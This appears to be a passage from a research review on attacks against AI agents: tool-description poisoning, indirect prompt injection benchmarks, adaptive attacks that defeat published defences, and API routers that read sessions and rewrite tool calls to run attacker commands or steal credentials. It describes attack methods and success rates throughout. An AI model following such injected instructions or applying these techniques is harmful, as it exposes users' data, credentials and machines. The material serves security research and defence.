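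The small size of the memory may also have made prediction easier. It began with 300 ordinary notes, and as it grew to 2,000, the attack's success rate fell to 43.1%, even though the attacker's notes were still there. More of the ordinary notes were presumably close to any request, so a rough prediction worked less often.

### Tools that compete for the agent's choice

An agent usually chooses a tool by reading the name and description that the tool's provider wrote. If there are many tools, a retriever first picks a shortlist and the model chooses from that. A provider can therefore attract requests by changing the wording, and an attacker can do the same for a malicious tool. Three studies of this kind of attack varied what the attacker knew about users' requests, or the requests themselves.

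In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave an agent five interchangeable tools for each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation. Without any attack, the agent chose each tool for about 20% of requests on average, though the models strongly preferred some tools. The attacker provided one of the five tools and could rewrite its name and description over ten rounds. After each round, the attacker learnt how often the agent had chosen the tool and saw some of the requests.

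The researchers tested how this information affected attacks on one model, DeepSeek Chat. The model selected the attacker's tool for about 74.4% of requests when the attacker had two example queries, and about 81.6% when the attacker had ten. The rate was still about 60% when the attacker saw no queries, no competing tools and not the full specification of the attacked tool. So roughly two thirds of the rise from 20% to 82% required no knowledge of users' queries.

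The other 22 points can't all be attributed to the queries, because the no-knowledge setting also hid the tools. In a separate test, hiding only the competing tools lowered the result from 81.6% to about 73%. If such losses add up, which the experiment doesn't establish, the queries accounted for at most about 13 points.

Even the attacker with "no knowledge" was learning from traffic. Each round's usage figure was based on the agent's responses to all 100 requests, so the attacker could keep the description that did best without reading any of them. An attacker with no feedback would have had to choose a description without knowing how well it worked. The measured rates are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best of the ten rounds and come from the same requests that guided the rewriting, with no held-out queries.

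Sneh and colleagues also tried a cruder attack, adding the same boasts to every tool's description regardless of the task. They wrote the boasts without seeing any requests. This beat the tailored descriptions on five of six models, by as much as 39 points on Grok 3 Mini. The exception was DeepSeek, the only model on which the researchers varied the number of example queries. But when the agent first rewrote every description in neutral language, the tailored versions did better on all six models. The rewriting easily removed the boasts, but descriptions built around what a tool does for its users kept some of their effect.

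### One invented request or seven

In ToolTweak's main tests, the model had access to every competing tool. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, consider the harder case in which the malicious tool must be shortlisted before the model can choose it. In their attack, ToolHijacker, the attacker knows the task but can't see the users' requests or the other tools, and can't query the agent. The attacker has a language model invent five ways of asking for the task, then writes one tool description intended to get the tool chosen for all of them.

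One version of the attack revises the description in whole sentences, using a language model's feedback. The other changes it token by token, using the gradients of a stand-in model, which show how each small change would affect that model's choice. The researchers tested seven tasks on each of two tool libraries, with 100 unseen requests per task. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the two versions succeeded on 96% and 92% of requests in a library of 199 tools, and on 85% and 84% in one of 9,650.

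On one task, Shi, Yuan and colleagues varied the number of invented requests. The token-by-token version succeeded 32% of the time with one invented request, 95% with five and 98% with seven. The sentence version succeeded at least 92% of the time, even with one. The malicious tool reached the shortlist every time, so the extra requests helped only by making the model more likely to choose it from there.

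This makes it hard to say how many queries an attacker needs. The difference probably arose because the token-level changes were fitted to the wording of the request when only one was available, and using several requests made them more general. The sentence version was general from the start because it began with a description of what the tool does and its instructions asked for something that would work for many requests. An attacker with few examples can therefore compensate by using a different method, at least on a task as narrow as this one.

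Another test on the same task removed each part of the tool's description in turn. One part matches the task so that the retriever finds the tool, and the other persuades the model to choose it. With both parts, the sentence version succeeded 99% of the time. Without the matching part, the tool reached the shortlist for 65% of requests and the model chose it for 63%. Without the persuasive part, it reached the shortlist every time, but the model chose it for only 5% of requests. Knowing the task helps the tool reach the shortlist, much as knowing the question got planted emails retrieved, but most of the remaining work is persuading the model to choose it.

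### Wording or topic

If a few invented requests work because they capture a topic, changing the wording of users' requests should make little difference. Jawad and Brunel (2026) tested this in *ToolFlood*. Their attack registers many tools to fill the whole shortlist and keep the agent from seeing any genuine ones. For each of ten tasks, the attacker had 100 example queries, and the researchers held out another 50 for testing. The attack added an average of 145 tools to a catalogue of 11,759 genuine ones. The attacker's tools took all five shortlist places for 91% of held-out queries, and the agent chose one of them for about 95%.

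When the attacker could add up to 100 tools, the agent chose one of them for 84.6% of the original queries. The researchers then kept the same tools and rewrote the queries in six ways, including paraphrasing them, making them more formal, padding them to more than 50 words and cutting them to eight words. The attack's success rate stayed between 82.8% and 86.0%. The share of queries for which the attacker held all five places on the shortlist fell more, from 89.4% to 78.0% when the queries were cut to eight words, but the agent still usually chose an attacking tool from the mixed shortlist.

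Losing the topic has a far larger effect than rewording. Jawad and Brunel also tested 200 normal-looking tools that weren't designed for any particular task. In the large catalogue, the agent chose one of them for at most 1% of queries. The figure stayed below 5% even in the catalogue of 199 genuine tools, where the added tools made up half the total. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the topic, because the untargeted tools also weren't selected for how well they covered the queries. But the gap between targeted and untargeted tools in the large catalogue was more than 90 points, compared with a two-point drop from rewording.

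In one comparison from the same study, each attacking tool repeated one example query and added a sentence on the same subject. Five such tools won 54% of held-out queries, ten won 67% and 25 won 88%. The number of examples and the number of tools rose together, so the growth doesn't measure the value of examples alone. ToolFlood's tools, each meant to cover a group of queries, won 64% with five and 93% with 25. This more sophisticated method helped most when the attacker could add only a few tools.

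Because attackers need only a rough idea of the topic, useful defences must work even against those who have it. Rewriting descriptions neutrally cut ToolTweak's success on DeepSeek from 81.6% to 48.6%, though tuning the description against that defence raised it to 59.7%. Limiting each publisher to two places on the shortlist cut ToolFlood's success from 84.8% to 41.4% and ended the complete takeovers. Jawad and Brunel point out that someone with several accounts could get round this limit, so it needs publisher identities that are hard to fake. Filters for suspicious text did little, since most of the attackers' descriptions resemble ordinary ones.

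### Requests that language models wrote

Together, the studies make a good case that an attacker who knows the type of task often doesn't need observed queries. A few plausible requests are enough to get planted text retrieved, and the gain from adding more ranges from large to almost none, depending on the method. The evidence for real deployments is weaker because no study here used private traffic. MIRAGE took its test questions from public datasets. The other papers used generated test requests, in most cases written by language models. Those model-written requests may closely resemble the queries that attackers invent with language models.

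ToolFlood's examples show how this affects the requests. One, listed under medical and health services, asks, "How has grocery store mobility been affected by the pandemic?" Few people would ask a health assistant that, but the ToolBench catalogue contains a tool for that statistic, and each test query was paired with a genuine tool that answers it. Another asks how to send a text message through a particular branded service in Pakistan. Requests like these probably favour the genuine tools, because they echo those tools' descriptions. They also favour the attacker, whose 100 examples came from the same process as the test queries. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

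Real traffic would differ in ways that no rephrasing test covers. A user's third message may be "and for the other one?", which doesn't name a topic, and employees use project and product names that an outsider has never heard. GASLITE's synthetic queries only sometimes worked as well as real ones, which suggests that such gaps can matter, but nobody has run the controlled comparison on a private deployment. Agents might narrow the gap, because many turn a user's message into a clearer instruction before they search for tools or notes, and a language model may be better at imitating another model's instructions than a person's half-finished sentence.

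ToolFlood's rewritten queries also all stayed within the ten task types, and Jawad and Brunel didn't test the attack on unfamiliar ones. PoisonedRAG targets exact questions and MIRAGE targets single facts, which are narrower still. An attacker who picks a task and invents requests for it can raise the chance of success on that task, s(q) in the earlier notation, without learning anything about p(q), that task's share of the traffic.

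The share of user requests about each topic can decide which attack is worth making. With 30 added tools per task, ToolFlood succeeded on every held-out query about text messaging and 62% of those about route planning. Targeting route planning would therefore work better only if users asked about it more than about 1.6 times as often as text messaging, which an attacker could not learn from invented requests, however many they wrote.

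## Hijacking AI agents with fixed and with tailored attacks

When an agent selects among documents or tools, a planted one has to be chosen over its competitors before it reaches the model. Many agents skip this selection and open the newest email or the web page the user named, so whatever an attacker has written there goes straight to the model. Hijacking then depends on whether the model follows the hidden instructions, and it is less obvious what the attacker gains from knowing the user's request. Several of the relevant measurements come from one test suite, AgentDojo.

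### AgentDojo's pairs of tasks

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, simulates four settings in which someone might use an agent: an office (called Workspace) with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; the messaging service Slack; a bank; and a travel service. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) explains that each test pairs a user task with an injection task. The user task is an ordinary request, such as adding an event to a calendar, and the injection task is something the attacker wants, such as stealing credit card data. While working on the user task, the agent reads data that contains a message telling it to do the injection task. The bank has 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks, which makes 144 pairs, and the whole suite has 97 user tasks and 629 pairs.

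The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the injection task. AgentDojo also measures how often the agent finishes the user's task, with and without an attack, because an agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero.

This design removes much of the advantage an attacker could get from knowing the traffic. Every pair counts equally, however often real users would make the request, and the agent encounters the attacker's text during the task. In the earlier notation, p(q) is fixed and s(q) is only the chance that the model follows the attacker's instructions. AgentDojo can still measure what an attacker gains by tailoring the text to a particular request.

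### Attacks that worked on unseen tasks

The CAISI exercise described earlier used AgentDojo. New attacks, which red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute helped write, raised the attack success rate on held-out office tasks from 11% to 81%. The target, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the models best at resisting AgentDojo's own attacks.

Testing on held-out tasks rules out attacks that work only by echoing the wording of certain requests, but the attacks could still exploit what office tasks have in common, since the held-out tasks also concern email, calendars and files. However, the attacks also succeeded in the banking, Slack and travel environments, and CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed "even without detailed information about the specific environment". A comparison with a second team that had the same access to the model but no sample of tasks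 would have shown how much of the 70-point gain came from the sample.

CAISI also varied the attacker's goal across five injection tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, success within 25 attempts would have been practically certain. The average reached only 80%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others worked nearly every time. Repeated attempts don't help much with attacks that nearly always fail, and an attacker who knows which ones those are can choose a better target.

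### What the user's name is worth

Alizadeh and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that vary only what the attacker knows. They attacked a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo's banking environment with a message that asked for personal data and was written as if it came from the user. They then changed only the names in the message.

| Names in the message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No names | 12.7% |
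| Correct user | 15.8% |
| Wrong user | 11.1% |
| Correct model | 14.3% |
| Wrong model | 11.1% |
| Correct user and correct model | 16.8% |

Knowing the user's name raised the attack's success rate by about three percentage points, and a wrong guess lowered it by about one and a half. Guessing therefore helps an attacker only if the guess has more than roughly a one-in-three chance of being right. These differences may rest on very few cases. The main tests combined 16 user tasks with four malicious requests, and if the comparison of names used the same 64 combinations, each case accounts for 1.6 points. The right name would then have added two successes, and the wrong name would have removed one.

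Someone could know a user's name without knowing anything the user asks. Other results in the study show larger effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked ordinary personal data in 93% of cases when the attacker's message did not mention a password, but leaked nothing when the message asked only for the password. Alizadeh and colleagues also added 32 banking tasks to the original 16 and found that attacks succeeded more often when the user was asking about account information, profile settings or security alerts, and less often when the user wanted to transfer money. They suggest that an attack is more likely to work when it resembles the user's task. If so, an attacker after personal data would do better at a bank whose customers mostly ask the agent to look things up.

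The extra tasks also made one defence less effective. Repeating the user's request after every tool call had cut the attack's success rate to zero on the original 16 tasks, but most of that protection disappeared on the larger set, even with the same model and the same kind of attack. The new tasks also involved more kinds of personal data, so the change can't be attributed entirely to what users asked for.

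### Attacks tuned to a defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. On AgentDojo, the success rate against two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. Against a model trained to ignore injections, it rose from 2% to 96%.

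The attackers had plenty of computing power and one of three levels of access: the model's parameters, its output scores, or only its text. Against one defence that relies on a hidden check, an attacker who didn't know about the check succeeded 76% of the time, while one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people, who collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset. An automated search broke 69% of the same scenarios.

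All three levels of access concern the target system rather than its users. Yet some of the successful messages that Nasr and colleagues reprint mention details of the user's task, such as a rescheduled meeting. The attacks seem to have been tailored to both the defence and the user's request, so the jump from 1% to 95% doesn't show what either kind of tailoring would achieve alone.

Three studies from 2026 again measured the gap between fixed and tailored attacks, and the attacker could see different things in each. He et al. (2026) compared the two kinds of attack on AgentDojo, but their comparison has the sampling problems described earlier. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, used 24 simulated business services, such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira, and had a language model write a new attack for each test. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set three leading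 models against each other as attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per contest.

| Study | What the tailored attacker could see | Before tailoring | After tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The target model; a sample of user tasks | 11% | 81% |
| Nasr and colleagues, two defences on AgentDojo | The defence and the target's responses | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | The defence's design; the agent's behaviour | 21.7% | 41.8% |
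| Dingeto and Leeney, Claude Haiku 4.5 | The exact user request; the tools; a judge's feedback | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| Jain and colleagues, three models | The aim of the scenario; the target's past answers; the scorer's feedback | 0–1% | 7.9–16.8% |

He and colleagues repeated their comparison on a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found a gap of 11.5 points, compared with 20 points on the first.

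### Why the margins differ so much

Dingeto and Leeney's study has one of the smallest margins in the table, 8.3 points, and its attacker knew the most about the user. They gave the attacking model the user's request before it wrote anything, so even the "before" figure is for an attack tailored to that request. A single tailored message succeeded in 55.2% of 96 scenarios. Sending the same message up to three times raised this to 68.8%, and rewriting it after each failure raised it to 77.1%. The 8.3-point difference between the last two figures is therefore the gain from feedback for an attacker who already knows the request. It is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −4 to +21 points, and comes from one target model.

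The choice of scenarios probably helped the unrevised attack. Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 while they were writing the benchmark. Haiku was also the target in this comparison. In such scenarios a decent first attempt often works, and repeating it works in many of the other cases.

Jain and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In three of their scenarios, an attacker that could look back at its earlier attempts and the target's answers won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker without that memory won none of 36. Each had 15 attempts per contest. But the researchers had designed and adjusted their scenarios so that attacks could start to succeed over several rounds, whereas the other study selected for easy wins. It isn't clear which study is closer to the situation of someone attacking a deployed agent.

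That person may not get any feedback, because someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't see what it did with the email, let alone a scorer's explanation of why the attack failed. But the attacker can rehearse on their own account with the same product. Jain and colleagues' replay test suggests how well rehearsal would work. They sent the messages from 62 successful contests again, unchanged, in new sessions. The attacks worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% on the other two models. Evidently, it helps an attacker to know which model an agent runs on. Compared with CAISI's result, this also suggests that tuned attacks are more likely to keep working after a change of task than after a change of model, though the two experiments differ in most other ways too.

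The target can also remember earlier rounds. In another test, attacks succeeded in 17 of 54 contests when it did, and in 31 of 54 when it started each round afresh. This memory does not help against an attacker who has practiced elsewhere.

Later work in 2026 has mostly strengthened the attackers, because fixed attacks have stopped working on the best models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes fixed templates as easy to filter. It also reports that attacking models trained by trial and error can fail to find even one success against leading models, which leaves them nothing to learn from, and names OpenAI's internal attacker GPT-Red as one reported exception. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that more capable models make better attackers. For jailbreaks, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) similarly finds that the two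 models almost completely withstood fixed methods of disguising a request, and that most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several attempts.

### One template for half the scenarios

If an attack works on almost any request, the attacker has no reason to study user traffic. The best evidence that such attacks exist comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

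Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including those where participants were only experimenting. Of the roughly 68,000 attempts that participants submitted for judging, 13% succeeded. Even on Claude Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37.

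The participants saw more than a real attacker normally would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, including the user's request, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They had also asked vendors to switch off the filters that often protect deployed systems. Every participant could see the user's request, so the competition can't show how much seeing it helped.

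The researchers looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly the same wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks built on one template, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four smaller groups covered eight, seven, five and three scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such "universal" attacks may exploit weaknesses that many models share in how they follow instructions.

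"Universal" needs some qualification. The 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models, although participants may never have tried the others. The template carried over between scenarios, but all 63 attacks came from one participant, who knew each request and could read each conversation and change a few words to suit it. The success of broader strategies also varied with the type of agent. Only one strategy ranked in the top three for all three types, which were agents that use tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer's screen.

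In the earlier formula, knowledge of traffic has no value if s(q) is the same for every request. For a template that works in 21 scenarios and fails in the other 20, s(q) varies widely. The template's score on a benchmark that weights all scenarios equally could be far too high or far too low for a particular deployment, depending on which scenarios the users' requests resemble. But an attacker who can easily send such a template to many agents may not care. Sending more messages substitutes for knowing which ones will work, at least until the volume exposes the attack.

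Attacks also transferred unevenly between models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses can therefore develop an attack against the most resistant one available. *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports high transfer rates, from 15 to 50% depending on the model, in an earlier competition with more than two million attempts.

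According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, and has since organised a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agent software in actual use. The best models have become harder to hijack. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes benchmark results from July in which an attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%.

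Those two pairs of numbers show that some cases are still much easier to attack than others. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured rate. The figures aren't enough to tell whether the difference comes from the user's request, the attacker's aim or the wording of the attack. Studying the traffic would help an attacker only if the user's request makes the difference.

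### Requests that leave an opening

Two of the 2026 studies suggest that the request makes a difference. On average, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9% of Jain and colleagues' contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.8%. But in a larger follow-up on a few scenarios, Opus revealed a secret password in 38 of 60 contests, and Gemini did in 12 of 60. When the task was judging research papers and the attacker forged a reviewer's score, the attack never worked on Opus but worked on Gemini in 47 of 60 contests. The researchers picked these scenarios after seeing large differences in the first results, but the differences held up in two further rounds of testing.

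An attacker who knows only that a company uses Gemini might expect to succeed about one time in six. One who also knows that the agent mainly assesses submissions from outsiders could expect to succeed much more often. The value of a defence also depends on what people use the system for. Adding a paragraph that told the target to trust the original task over later additions cut successful attacks across six scenarios from 110 to 70 out of 270. It reduced forged reviews from 13 successes in 45 to none, but made no difference to the leaked password.

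Dingeto and Leeney's results suggest that the wording of a user's request affects how often attacks succeed. Most of their scenarios rely on a request that leaves something open, such as asking the agent to reply to urgent messages without naming a recipient. Without any added defence, these attacks succeeded from 32% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% on Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate group, the user set an explicit limit, for example by telling the agent to update only the description of a ticket. Attacks that tried to get the agent past such a limit succeeded at most 2% of the time on all eight models. The attacker's goals also differed between the two groups, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone. Still, an attacker would benefit from seeing that a company's staff habitually give loose instructions, and the company could reduce that advantage by building tighter limits into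 its standard requests.

As a defence, He and colleagues trained two small models to reason, before each step, about whether the next action follows from the user's request. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.9% of the time against one model and 3.8% against the other, and none reached 10%. A defence like this should work well against an all-purpose template, because a malicious action unrelated to the request is easy to spot. It may also make knowledge of the request more useful to attackers, who now need an action that looks like part of the task.

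Nobody has yet measured how much it helps an attack when the harmful action resembles the user's task. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an important email as read while sorting an inbox. They left varying the degree of resemblance to later work.

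## API routers that read the sessions they attack

The operator of an API router can change the model's answers on their way back to the user, so the operator doesn't have to get the model to obey planted instructions, as someone who plants an email or a document does. The operator can also watch the session live, as described earlier.

People use routers because one account gives them access to models from many companies, often at a lower price or in countries where a provider doesn't sell directly. OpenRouter, one of the largest, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month (cited in Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *KeyPooling*, studies how one customer can detect another's prompts when a router shares one provider account among its customers.

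### Why encryption does not keep the router out

Transport layer security (TLS), the encryption used by secure websites, protects a message between the two ends of a connection. A user who adopts a router sets its address as the destination for requests, which makes the router one of those ends. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* how the router decrypts the request, picks an account with a model provider, and sends the request on over a second encrypted connection. The answer comes back the same way. An eavesdropper on either connection learns very little, but the router has everything in plain text, including the user's prompts, the files the agent has read and any passwords in them.

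An agent's traffic also contains tool calls, which are structured instructions from the model to take actions such as running a command or editing a file. A coding agent carries these out on the user's machine. If the router replaces one valid command with another, the agent has no original to compare it with. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found no provider that used cryptography to tie the tool call an agent receives to the one the model produced.

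Routers also buy access from each other. Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who pays a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller uses an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company running the model. Every business in this chain can read and alter the traffic, but the developer chose only the first. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* adds that one compromised router can change a tool call without the other routers detecting it.

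### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. They opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent running in an isolated environment. The agent worked on randomly selected programming tasks that involved running commands, installing software and handling files. The researchers executed every tool call the routers returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also let their own credentials pass through the routers to see whether anyone would use them.

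Nine routers, one paid and eight free, rewrote a tool call so that it ran an attacker's command or installed an attacker's software. The researchers also sent Amazon cloud credentials through free routers, and in 17 cases someone later used them. In one case, someone emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that the researchers had stocked with less than $50. Two of the eight free routers that rewrote tool calls timed the attack using information about the session. One used the number of requests so far and the other used the kind of session, so a short test would probably have missed both attacks.

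Nine out of 428 is 2.1%, which is best read as a minimum because the researchers counted only confirmed cases, and a router that copies a password leaves no trace until someone uses the password. They also couldn't always tell which business in a chain was responsible, so some of the nine may be honest resellers with a dishonest supplier.

The results are weak evidence on whether paying for a router makes it safer. The observed rate among paid routers, one in 28, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. None of the paid routers led to misuse of the Amazon credentials, but a sample of 28 would show no cases about 30% of the time even if paid routers led to misuse as often as free ones.

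### Real sessions on decoy routers

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily real users' traffic can reach an operator those users never chose. They posted one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people generated 100 million tokens with it, and the researchers could see more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

They then set up decoy routers with deliberately weak security on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Outsiders made more than 40,000 unauthorised attempts to use the decoys, which eventually became part of other people's routing chains. The decoys carried about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The people running those sessions had no practical way of knowing that their traffic passed through a decoy, since they had set up only the first router in the chain.

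All 440 sessions were open to injected commands, and in 401 of them (91%) the agent was running commands without asking a person first. An attacker who altered a command in every session would have reached all 401. Targeting only the unattended sessions would have reached the same 401 and avoided the other 39, where a person might have noticed the command and refused it. In this sample, reading the sessions would therefore have helped an attacker stay hidden, but not reach more unattended sessions.

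These users may not be typical. Their traffic reached the decoys through leaked keys and badly secured routers, and people who buy access that way may be less cautious than others about approving commands.

### Reading the session and rewriting the answer

A router operator can both read a session and rewrite the answers in it, and the field study doesn't separate the two. Liu and colleagues tested four agent programs in a laboratory and showed that rewritten tool calls nearly always arrived in a form the program accepted, but they didn't measure whether the agents then ran those calls.

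In a July 2026 experiment reported in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues wrote 400 malicious tool calls, split evenly between running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing data and tampering with software dependencies. They inserted each call into recorded runs of three real programming tasks, which made 1,200 runs per setting. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The four insertion methods ranged from replacing the model's whole answer to regenerating it so that the explanation matched the new action.

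None of the agents blocked any injected calls in any of these settings. Stricter permission modes didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it works by instructing the model, so it has no effect on a tool call the model didn't write. Other modes ask a model to review risky actions, but those review requests went through the same router.

Fu and colleagues timed each injection at random. Their attacker knew the user was programming and wrote calls that would look normal in that setting, but didn't wait for a suitable request. The attack still succeeded every time, so its success came almost entirely from being able to rewrite the answer. Because s(q) was the same for every request tested, knowing the query distribution would not have improved the attack.

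The experiment covers only three tasks, and the researchers ran each combination once. They also left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, because they wanted to test automated behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show how often an attentive user would catch a bad command. The user might see few other signs of an attack, since the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

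The two selective routers in the field study are also weak evidence that attackers study traffic as a whole. They reacted to the current session, and one apparently needed only a count of requests. Liu and colleagues don't report any operator who worked out what customers usually ask and designed an attack around it. An operator with months of logs could do this, and it might help with attacks that need material prepared in advance or with planting documents in another system.

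### Routers elsewhere in the market

The 428 routers come from the cheap end of the market. Most came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones run on one of two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues excluded enterprise and invitation-only services.

In a study from November, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services from another segment, those with English-language sites that accept credit cards or PayPal. They sent ordinary requests for code and installation help, screened 3,332 responses and confirmed no injected content. If the responses were independent, the true rate of injections that this screening would confirm is probably below 0.09% of responses.

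That limit applies to responses, while the field study's 2.1% applies to routers. If 2.1% of the services in this segment injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time, so the two studies don't conflict. Wu and colleagues also sent each request on its own, with no credentials, long sessions or executed commands. A router that acts only in real agent sessions would have passed their test.

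The researchers did find that four services returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. The first round of tests produced 30 such calls, 24 of them from one service, and a second round 11 to 18 days later produced none. The calls named a dummy tool that the researchers had declared, and outside observers can't tell whether the router or the model caused them. Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official provider counted for the same requests. The extra tokens could come from hidden instructions added by the router or from different token accounting.

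A company that runs its own router avoids dishonest resellers, but attackers can still compromise the router. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source router, and Fu and colleagues note that in March 2026 someone released malicious versions of it that collected credentials. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a guide to the field study, describes a later flaw that let any logged-in LiteLLM user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. The developers published fixes in August. Nobody seems to have measured how common malicious behaviour is among enterprise routers.

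### Checks on the user's machine

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can adopt without a provider's help. The best was a policy gate, a program that inspects each command before the agent runs it. Their gate is fail-closed, so it blocks downloads from unlisted sites and installs of unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious commands in the test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless ones, all of them downloads from sites the list had missed. In a further test, attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time.

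According to the guide to the study, a gate with a list of sites but no list of packages would miss a malicious package on a trusted site. The guide also warns that in Claude Code, a gate that crashes or stalls does not stop the command, so the gate's author has to make it refuse whatever it can't process.

The second defence, anomaly screening, scores each tool call for suspicious features such as risky command patterns. It flagged 89.0% of plain injections and about half of the subtler ones, but also 6.7% of harmless calls. If one tool call in 1,000 were malicious, the screen would raise about 75 false alarms for every plain injection it caught. When its false-alarm rate was held to 1%, it caught only 43.5% of plain injections. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to decide what a person should review first.

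The third is a log of every request and response that nobody can edit afterwards. It doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident it shows which sessions and credentials a bad router handled. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so a million entries take up about 1.3 gigabytes.

Fu and colleagues tested a similar list of permitted sites and packages and got much worse results. They also tried having a separate model review each pending action.

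| Defence | Tested by | Malicious calls stopped | Cost to harmless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Liu and colleagues | 100% | Blocked 1.0% of them |
| Anomaly screening | Liu and colleagues | 89.0% of plain injections (flagged) | Flagged 6.7% of them |
| List of permitted sites and packages | Fu and colleagues | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% of all blocked calls were harmless |
| Review by a separate model | Fu and colleagues | 39.1–64.4% | 9.0–53.2% of all blocked calls were harmless |

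The first and third rows differ mainly because the studies tested different attacks. Liu and colleagues' malicious commands all fetched something from an unlisted site or installed an unlisted package, which is what the gate checks for. A quarter of Fu and colleagues' attacks introduced bugs into the user's code, and many of those involve no site or package. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how a gate would perform against an attacker who uses varied methods. The figures in the last column also need to be compared with care, because the two studies measured them differently.

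File edits never triggered a review, and 49 of the 400 malicious calls were edits, so even a perfect reviewing model would have stopped only about 88% of the attacks. The reviewing models also used a direct connection to their providers, because a dishonest router could have altered their verdicts. Someone who uses a router because no provider serves their country may not have such a connection.

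### Signed answers

None of these defences can prove that a tool call came from the model. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their answers, much as mail servers sign emails so that the recipient can detect changes. The user's software would check the signature before running a tool call.

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a version of this that signs only the parts of an answer that the agent will act on, in a standard form that survives reformatting. If a router removes the signature, the check fails. Signing the entire answer would cause the check to fail on honest routers too, because they often reformat answers. Encrypting everything between the user and the provider would also prevent tampering, but a router has to read part of each request to know where to send it. On a popular open-source router, the scheme rejected every altered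 response and no genuine ones, and it added 0.0167% to the response time.

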